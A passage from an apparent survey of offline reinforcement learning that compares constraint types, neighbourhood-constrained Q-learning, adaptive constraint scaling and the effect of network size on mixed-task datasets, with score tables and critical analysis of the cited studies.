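*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing methods into three groups and adds a fourth, the neighbourhood constraint. Its "density constraint" is a distribution constraint. A sample constraint allows only recorded actions into the Bellman backup, while a neighbourhood constraint also allows actions within a set distance of a recorded one.

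| Constraint | What it needs from the behaviour policy | How an OOD action can still enter |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Good average behaviour | A small divergence still allows some probability on unseen actions, and a single-peaked policy can average modes |
| Support | A shape that a model can learn accurately | The model may give probability to the gap between modes |
| Sample | Good actions that appear often enough | Not through backups, but the final policy can average recorded actions |
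| Neighbourhood | Many recorded actions near each state, and gaps wider than the neighbourhoods | Backups can use actions just outside the support, and the final policy can average |

Mao and colleagues support their criticism of density constraints by proving that a policy within a KL divergence of 2ε from the data can improve on the behaviour policy's return by at most 2R_max√ε/(1−γ)², where R_max is the largest reward per step. At γ = 0.99 this limit is 20,000 R_max√ε, but no policy can earn more than 100 R_max, so the bound is informative only when the KL divergence is below about 0.00005. The hallway-and-room example is a more convincing reason to worry about density constraints.

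They also prove that if the dataset contains enough actions at a state, the neighbourhoods together cover the support and extend at most one radius beyond it. A large radius can therefore allow actions in the gap between two modes, as large corrections can in PLAS. Even for one-dimensional data on [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1], the theorem requires about 106 recorded actions at one state for a radius of 0.1 and 95% confidence. A dataset with continuous states usually has only one action per state, so in practice the method relies on the network generalising between nearby states.

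### Searching around each recorded action

Adaptive neighbourhood-constrained Q-learning (ANQ) gives poor actions a larger radius than good ones, ε exp(−αA(s,a)), so that it searches more widely where the data are weak. An auxiliary network takes a recorded state and action and outputs a shift μ(s,a). It maximises

Q(s, a + μ(s,a)) − λ exp(αA(s,a)) ‖μ(s,a)‖.

ANQ then fits a state value V to the Q-values of the shifted actions, using an asymmetric squared error that gives weight τ to underestimates and 1 − τ to overestimates. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest of these Q-values. The Bellman target is r + γV(s'). Finally, ANQ trains a deterministic policy to match the shifted actions, using a squared error whose weights increase with the actions' advantage.

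Since the shift starts from one recorded action, the backup does not average actions that pass on opposite sides of an obstacle. But ANQ replaces the fixed radius with a penalty, so how far an action can move depends on the critic. The network moves an action as long as Q rises by more than λ exp(αA) per unit of distance. If the critic's error makes Q rise steeply toward a gap in the recorded actions, the backup can use actions from inside the gap. Mao and colleagues found that lowering λ raised the learned Q-values, which diverged in some runs.

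The last step can also bring back the averaging problem at test time, because it fits a single action by squared error.

Rare good actions also raise V less than they would if it were a true maximum. The experiments used τ = 0.7 for locomotion and 0.9 for mazes. Without any shifts, if 5% of the actions at a state are worth 2 and the rest 0, V is 0.22 at τ = 0.7 and 0.64 at τ = 0.9. IQL, a sample-constraint method, uses the same kind of regression, so its values depend on how common the good actions are, even though its backups never use unseen actions.

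Mao and colleagues compared the four groups on 15 locomotion datasets and six robot mazes from D4RL, with five training runs each. The table shows the average normalised scores. SPOT, a 2022 support-constraint method, uses a learned density model to keep the policy on likely actions.

| Method | Constraint | Locomotion | Robot mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | Density | 67.5 | 20.0 |
| CQL | Density | 67.3 | 36.3 |
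| IQL | Sample | 68.9 | 65.4 |
| BEAR | Support | 38.8 | 23.7 |
| SPOT | Support | 76.0 | 59.9 |
| ANQ | Neighbourhood | 79.6 | 73.6 |

ANQ scored highest on both sets of tasks, but the two support methods differ by 37 points on locomotion, so the kind of constraint explains only part of a method's score. ANQ's lead over SPOT was about the same on medium data, which come from one policy, as on medium-expert data, which come from two.

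In a more relevant experiment, Mao and colleagues mixed random and expert data in different proportions. ANQ generally beat CQL, IQL and SPOT, and its lead grew as the expert share fell. The researchers tuned CQL and SPOT for each dataset but used one value of λ for ANQ, so better tuning does not explain ANQ's lead. ANQ also did better with a radius that depended on advantage than with a fixed one. However, like other datasets that include random data, these mixtures mainly test whether a method can ignore bad actions.

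### Learning the strength during training

The algorithm can also set the constraint strength itself. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for the weight on the Q-value in TD3+BC. Its method, ASPC, updates the actor with the current weight, then calculates how a small change in the weight would have altered the result. It adjusts the weight to improve TD3+BC's objective, with penalties for sudden changes in the average Q-value and in the imitation error.

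On 39 D4RL datasets, ASPC averaged 77.9, compared with 57.0 for TD3+BC with its usual fixed weight of 2.5. When Tan and colleagues retrained TD3+BC with the weight fixed at the final value ASPC had learned for each dataset, it averaged 71.8. Most of the gain therefore comes from finding a suitable weight for each dataset, and the rest from changing it during training. All these versions used a larger, normalised critic. With the original critic, ASPC often overestimated Q-values so badly that training failed.

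ASPC's learned weight settled near 0.1 on narrow expert data from a robotic hand, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, and rose above 10 on the mazes, which lets the policy follow the critic. But ASPC applies the same weight to every state at any given time, and its imitation term still pulls the policy towards the average recorded action. The hallway-and-room problem would therefore return on a dataset that was as narrow as the hand data in some states and as varied as the mazes in others.

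## Adding data from other tasks, and the effect of network size

Most of the methods described so far change the constraint, the policy class or the critic, and usually keep the networks small. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 study by a team at Meta, suggests that network size can matter more. When the team added data from other tasks to datasets that were already good enough to learn a task, the learned policies became much worse. Larger networks recovered most of the lost performance, even though the policies were still Gaussians fitted by a forward-KL projection, which averages separate modes.

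### The MOOD datasets

The team's testbed, MOOD (Multi Objective Offline DMC), has 15 tasks, such as standing, walking and running, spread across four simulated bodies: a cheetah, a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid. For each task, the team trained five agents online with TD3 and kept a random tenth of their training transitions. This gives 500,000 transitions per task, or 5 million for the humanoid. The team also collected a million transitions per body from agents rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar states. It left out the humanoid here because its exploring agents mostly fell over.

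A single-task dataset contains only the data collected for the target task. A mixed dataset adds the data collected for other tasks with the same body, relabelled for the target task. Even the single-task data come from five agents at all stages of training, so the comparison measures the effect of adding data from other tasks, not of pooling policies in general.

A score of 100 equals the best return of any recorded trajectory. The team ran over 50,000 experiments and tuned each method separately for each dataset by testing policies in the simulator. The table shows how scores changed from single-task to mixed data for the usual small networks with two layers of 256 units.

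| Body | IQL | AWAC | TD3+BC | TD3, no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 95.1 → 79.1 | 97.2 → 91.1 | 95.7 → 88.1 | 58.9 → 81.4 |
| Humanoid | 74.8 → 26.1 | 70.6 → 18.2 | 47.1 → 11.7 | 3.5 → 3.9 |
| Quadruped | 94.5 → 88.7 | 91.9 → 74.8 | 87.3 → 80.8 | 45.5 → 61.6 |
| Walker | 95.8 → 90.9 | 95.8 → 92.2 | 96.5 → 95.5 | 76.5 → 92.9 |

Adding data from other tasks lowered the total score across the four bodies by 21% for IQL, 22% for AWAC and 15% for TD3+BC. The paper reports larger percentages because it divides by the lower, mixed-data totals. About two thirds of each loss comes from the humanoid. When the humanoid's task was to stand, AWAC succeeded with data from agents learning any one of three tasks (standing, walking or running), but it scored close to zero with all three datasets combined.

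TD3 improved by 30% in total, and all of the improvement was on the three bodies with exploration data. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes a similar result from 2022, in which ordinary algorithms outperformed specialised offline methods on exploratory data. Few actions are OOD in such datasets, as with the random data discussed earlier.

### Evidence of averaging

The team considered four explanations for the losses in performance. The constraint might keep the policy too close to irrelevant behaviour, the networks might be too small, the critics might overestimate the value of actions poorly covered by the data, or AWAC's and IQL's advantage weights might be too noisy.

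The first explanation includes the averaging problem. To look for it, the team trained a flexible density model on the cheetah data and reweighted it by advantage to estimate π*, the distribution that AWAC tries to imitate. It then calculated the best-fitting Gaussian at a randomly chosen state. On the mixed data for the running task, the Gaussian's centre was far from the peak of the target. (The paper says it was far from the target's mean, but a forward-KL Gaussian has the same mean as its target, so "peak" is probably what it intends.)

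The plots are direct evidence that AWAC's target can have several modes and that a Gaussian averages them. But they come from a task where AWAC's score fell only from 91.6 to 73.1, not from the humanoid tasks, where the drops were largest. They also do not show how often the averaged action was out of distribution.

### Larger networks

The larger actor has five layers of 1,024 units, and the larger critics have three layers of 256. For the humanoid, this makes the actor about 45 times as large as before and each critic about 1.7 times as large. IQL's separate state-value network is about 13 times as large as before. The table shows the humanoid scores.

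| Method | Single-task data, small networks | Mixed data, small networks | Mixed data, large networks, 2 critics | Mixed data, large networks, 5 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 74.8 | 26.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| AWAC | 70.6 | 18.2 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
| TD3+BC | 47.1 | 11.7 | 83.7 | 86.2 |
| TD3 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 4.7 |

The three constrained methods did better on mixed data with large networks than on single-task data with small ones, and two critics were enough for most of the gain. Larger networks did not replace the constraint. TD3, which has none, did not improve on the humanoid, and its total over the four bodies fell from 240 to about 202 with two critics.

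The paper has no results for large networks on single-task MOOD data, so larger networks might help on any dataset. But the scoring scale limits how much they could help on single-task data. A score of 100 matches the best recorded trajectory, and no humanoid score in the paper exceeds 98.6. If 100 is roughly the ceiling, larger networks could have raised single-task scores by at most 25 points for IQL and 29 for AWAC, compared with the 66 and 70 they added on mixed data. They must therefore have helped more on the mixed data, and once the networks are large, the extra tasks can lower IQL's score by at most about 8 points.

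The team also tried a residual architecture, which adds shortcuts between layers and normalises their outputs. It had about the same capacity as the plain large networks and did no better on MOOD.

### Choosing among sampled actions by Q-value

One remedy for an overly conservative policy is to leave training unchanged and alter how the trained policy selects actions. Evaluation sampling draws 50 actions from the Gaussian policy and executes the one with the highest Q-value. SfBC does the same with samples from a diffusion model.

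In principle this can undo averaging. In the earlier example with data on [−2, −1] and [1, 2], about a third of the Gaussian's samples fall in one of the two intervals, so 50 draws almost certainly include a good action. The chance drops quickly with more action dimensions. Suppose two sources differ in this way in all six of the cheetah's action dimensions, so that a good action must fall in the same source's interval in every dimension. If the Gaussian treats the dimensions as independent, 50 draws include a good action only about 0.2% of the time. The critic must also rank the good actions above those in the gap, where it has no data.

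With large networks and five critics, evaluation sampling raised AWAC's score from 86.7 to 95.6 on the quadruped but lowered it from 88.3 to 78.6 on the humanoid. IQL and TD3+BC showed the same pattern. The team attributes the difference to the exploration data, which let the critic learn about a wider range of actions for every body except the humanoid.

On D4RL's robot mazes, evaluation sampling raised IQL's average from 65.2 to 77.2. The paper says that it hurt on all the locomotion datasets, but the appendix shows a more varied picture. With the residual architecture, IQL improved on six of the nine. Its total still fell by 138 points because of large losses on the other three:

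| Dataset | IQL, mean action | IQL, best of 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 93.4 | 44.2 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 110.5 | 29.1 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 111.4 | 112.9 |
| Hopper medium | 98.1 | 73.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 52.9 | 58.2 |

The two largest losses are on data from two policies. They could occur if the Gaussian's mean was close to the expert's action while many of its samples were not, as in the unequal case of the two-interval example. But sampling during evaluation also fails on Hopper medium, which comes from a single policy, so the failure does not require pooled data.

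Park and colleagues, who compared AWR with DDPG+BC, propose another adjustment at test time. Their method takes one action from the policy and moves it up the critic's gradient:

a ← a + β ∇_a Q(s,a).

This method starts from one action and takes one small step, so it is less likely than a search over 50 samples to find an isolated error in the critic. It is also less able to move from the middle of a gap to either side. It outperformed both plain IQL and selection among samples on many of the eight tasks tested.

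### Critic ensembles and resampled data

To test whether overestimated values caused the losses, the team trained five critics instead of two and penalised disagreement between them. The value used in the Bellman backup was

(average of the Q-values) − λ × (average absolute difference between pairs of critics).

With two critics and λ = 0.5, this equals the smaller of the two values, which TD3 uses. Using five critics instead of two raised the total over the four bodies from 355.9 to 367.3 for AWAC, and by less than three points for IQL and TD3+BC.

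The last explanation is the bias and noise in AWAC's estimate of its weighted objective, which arise because AWAC draws each batch uniformly and rescales the weights to sum to one within the batch. The team tested an alternative, advantage sampled actor critic (ASAC), which draws each transition with probability proportional to exp(A/β), where A is the transition's advantage and β is the temperature, and weights all drawn transitions equally. ASAC scored about the same as AWAC or slightly worse, so noisy weights were probably not the main problem.

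The team concludes that network size was the key factor and that the other remedies helped only marginally. However, its MOOD results for evaluation sampling, extra critics and ASAC all use large networks, which had already recovered most of the lost performance, so they do not show whether these remedies would have helped a small network. The conclusion also fits the quadruped results less well. There, larger networks raised AWAC's score only from 74.8 to 78.6, while extra critics took it to 86.7 and evaluation sampling took it to 95.6.

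### Why richer policies and reverse KL collapsed

Performance collapsed both with a policy that could represent several modes and with a loss that selects one of them. The team had expected either change to fix the averaging.

The reverse-KL test used a trained density model of the behaviour policy, which generates an action one dimension at a time with a mixture of ten squashed Gaussians for each dimension. The test added one of two terms to TD3's actor objective. The forward term rewards the policy for giving high probability to actions drawn from the density model, and it performed much like TD3+BC, as expected. The reverse term rewards the policy for taking actions to which the density model assigns high probability, and it performed far worse.

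A less accurate density model improved the reverse version. When the team fixed the width of the model's Gaussians at 0.2 and then at 0.5 instead of learning it, the model's log-likelihood fell from 1.09 bits per dimension to 0.01 and then −0.54, but the policy's returns rose. The team concludes that averaging regularises the policy, which stops it from settling too early on a poor part of the data.

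A simpler possible explanation is that the blurred model is a weaker constraint, which lets the Q-values move the policy between peaks more easily. Near a Gaussian peak of width s, the log-density pulls an action at distance d back with a strength of about d/s². At d = 0.5, widening the peak from s = 0.2 to s = 0.5 reduces this pull from 12.5 to 2. This explanation matches the earlier calculation of a reverse-KL policy stuck at the wrong peak. The team's loss plots also show a steep basin around the reverse-KL solution, with the Q-value term far from its optimum.

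The test of richer policies replaced AWAC's Gaussian with either a mixture of five Gaussians or a normalising flow, which passes noise through a few invertible layers. Both beat a Gaussian when the agent could keep collecting data. Offline, they learned more slowly and ended with much lower scores, even on single-task data, so conflict between tasks cannot be the only reason for the collapse.

The flow was also a weak test of the idea because it had only two extra layers and, according to the same appendix, simple flows of this kind could not fit the mixed data closely. Policies with several modes have done better in other experiments. In the LAPO benchmark, a mixture greatly improved AWAC on backward running, and diffusion policies have done well when trained by other methods. The collapse shows that these combinations of policy and loss are hard to train offline, but it does not show that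 policies with several modes are worse in general.

### What the larger networks may have changed

A larger actor may be better at distinguishing the sources by state, because its output can change more sharply between, say, a running humanoid and a standing one. Suppose one source takes the action −1.5, another takes 1.5, and they occupy neighbouring regions of the state space. If the policy's mean can change by at most L per unit of state, it must lie between −1 and 1 over a band at least 2/L wide. That minimum width is 0.2 at L = 10 and 0.02 at L = 100, so a network that can fit steeper changes will average the two actions in fewer states.

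This would explain why Gaussian policies did so well on the mixed data, but it cannot help when different tasks lead to different actions in the same state. In those states, the advantage weights, which depend on the relabelled rewards, have to determine which action the policy learns, so the critic's accuracy matters too.

The study enlarged actors and critics together, so its results do not separate the effects of actor size and critic size. The team says that it made the actor deeper because actor size mattered more, but gives no figures. AWAC has no separate state-value network and its critics barely grew, so most of its gain probably came from the larger actor. The larger actor could also have improved the critic's training, because AWAC's Bellman backups use actions sampled from the actor. IQL's backups never use the actor's actions, yet IQL improved almost as much. Better backup actions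 are therefore not necessary for a similar gain, although IQL's larger value network may have contributed to its improvement.

Two studies of online learning had different results. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* found that shrinking the actor lowered performance and increased overfitting in the critic.

In the same experiments, *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) trained the smallest actor on data collected by the largest. This brought no clear improvement, so poor data collection may not be the only problem with a small actor. By contrast, *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) enlarged a diffusion actor to as many as 106 million parameters with a fixed critic, which brought no large gain. More capacity may help little when an actor is already big enough for its task.

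Larger networks may also generalise better to states outside the dataset. Park and colleagues compared IQL policies with expert policies on six D4RL tasks while training continued online. In many of the tasks, the error fell only on states the policy itself visited and stayed flat on recorded states. This suggests that the offline policies were already about as good as they could be on recorded states. In a separate test, expert data with added noise often gave better policies than cleaner data because it covered more states. MOOD's extra tasks also add coverage, but a small network may be unable to use it.

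Training length may also be a factor. The humanoid runs all lasted 5 million steps, with 512 transitions per step. The mixed data are three times as large as the single-task data, so training drew each mixed transition only about 171 times, compared with about 512 times for each single-task transition. If larger networks learn more from each step, having fewer draws per transition would harm them less.

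### D4RL and imbalanced data

The team trained both small and large networks on D4RL's locomotion and maze datasets, a comparison missing from MOOD. The locomotion data come from agents working on the target task, while the maze data come from a controller heading for many different goals. The table shows average scores without evaluation sampling. The large networks use the residual architecture and five critics, and the small ones use two critics.

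| Method | Locomotion, small | Locomotion, large | Robot mazes, small | Robot mazes, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 85.8 | 88.1 | 59.2 | 65.2 |
| AWAC | 83.1 | 87.7 | 35.3 | 64.7 |
| TD3+BC | 79.8 | 83.2 | 31.0 | 50.7 |

Larger networks helped more in the mazes, as expected from the MOOD results. However, much of the gain for AWAC and TD3+BC came from the residual architecture, since with plain large networks and five critics they averaged only 45.6 and 33.4 there, respectively. At a junction, even a larger actor cannot identify the goal the controller was heading for, because the state does not include it. The improvement in the mazes therefore probably depends on better value estimates or better generalisation.

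Small networks already performed well on data that mixed two skill levels of the same task. On the three medium-expert datasets, AWAC scored 93.0, 100.8 and 109.7 with small networks, which left little room for improvement with larger ones.

AWAC's total on the nine locomotion datasets reached 816 with evaluation sampling used wherever it helped, compared with 791 published for Diffusion Q-learning. IQL reached 463 on the six mazes, compared with 421 for the best earlier method in the comparison. These comparisons somewhat favour the new results, because the team tested both ways of executing the policy on each dataset and kept the better score.

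The paper also uses the imbalanced datasets of Hong and colleagues, in which 90% of the trajectories are random and 10% come from a better policy. It argues that return-weighted sampling is unnecessary if the networks are large enough. This holds for IQL, which averaged 83 with large networks and uniform sampling and 80 with return weighting, but not for TD3+BC, which averaged at most 54 with large networks and 79 with return weighting.

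### Later evidence on size

*Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (Cetin, Touati and Ollivier, 2024) reused the MOOD data to train a single model that can be given a new reward function after training. On the humanoid, the model scored close to zero without advantage weighting and performed well with it. On pure exploration data, advantage weighting lowered the scores. These results support the finding that the humanoid data require a constraint while exploratory data may not. The study did not test the effect of network size.

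Two studies found that larger models do better on data from many tasks, but that the gains level off. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) found large improvements between 32 million and 308 million parameters and little more at 736 million, though the largest model was also trained with smaller batches. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar plateau, which came at smaller sizes on easier tasks. Its pure imitation model, which has no critic, also improved with size, so larger networks can help through the policy alone.

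Other studies found limits to the benefits of larger networks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained networks of up to 591 million parameters on a billion transitions from long simulated robot tasks. The larger networks did better on some tasks but did not master them, and sometimes did worse. Replacing Gaussian policies with flow policies or adding critics did not substantially help either. The datasets had broad coverage, so missing data is an unlikely cause. Park, Frans and colleagues instead attribute the poor results to errors that build up over many Bellman backups, and methods that used fewer, longer backups did much better. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) reports that very deep networks helped agents that collect their own data but gave little benefit in preliminary offline tests, where four layers often worked best.

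None of these studies repeats the MOOD comparison, in which the target task's data stay the same while data from other tasks are added.

### Pooling data from different robots

Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, ran a similar comparison with 16 simulated robots. They trained IQL on each robot separately and then trained one shared policy on all the data. With expert data, pooling made almost no difference. When 70% of the data came from early, poor stages of training, the average return fell only from 39.4 to 37.6, but individual robots changed a great deal:

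| Robot | Trained alone | Trained on pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 (four legs) | 13.8 | 52.4 |
| Unitree Go1 (four legs) | 14.5 | 40.1 |
| Unitree H1 (two legs) | 54.5 | 6.0 |
| Unitree G1 (two legs) | 78.9 | 0.9 |

Abe and colleagues trace the losses on the two-legged robots to the shared network, where an update that helps one robot can undo an update that helps another. These losses do not require conflicting actions in the same state, because the policy receives a description of the robot's body and can tell which robot each state came from. They found that the robots' actor gradients pointed in opposing directions more often with more poor data and more varied robots. Among robots whose return changed by more than 10, better-aligned gradients were associated with larger gains (a correlation of 0.815), but only six robots met that condition.

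Abe and colleagues' remedy is to group robots with similar bodies and update the actor for one group at a time. On the forward-walking data with 70% poor transitions, this raised the average return from 37.6 to 52.0. Ordinary IQL with the same number of updates reached 44.2, so nearly half of the gain came from the extra updates. They tested the method only on simulated walking and left real robots and manipulation tasks to future work.
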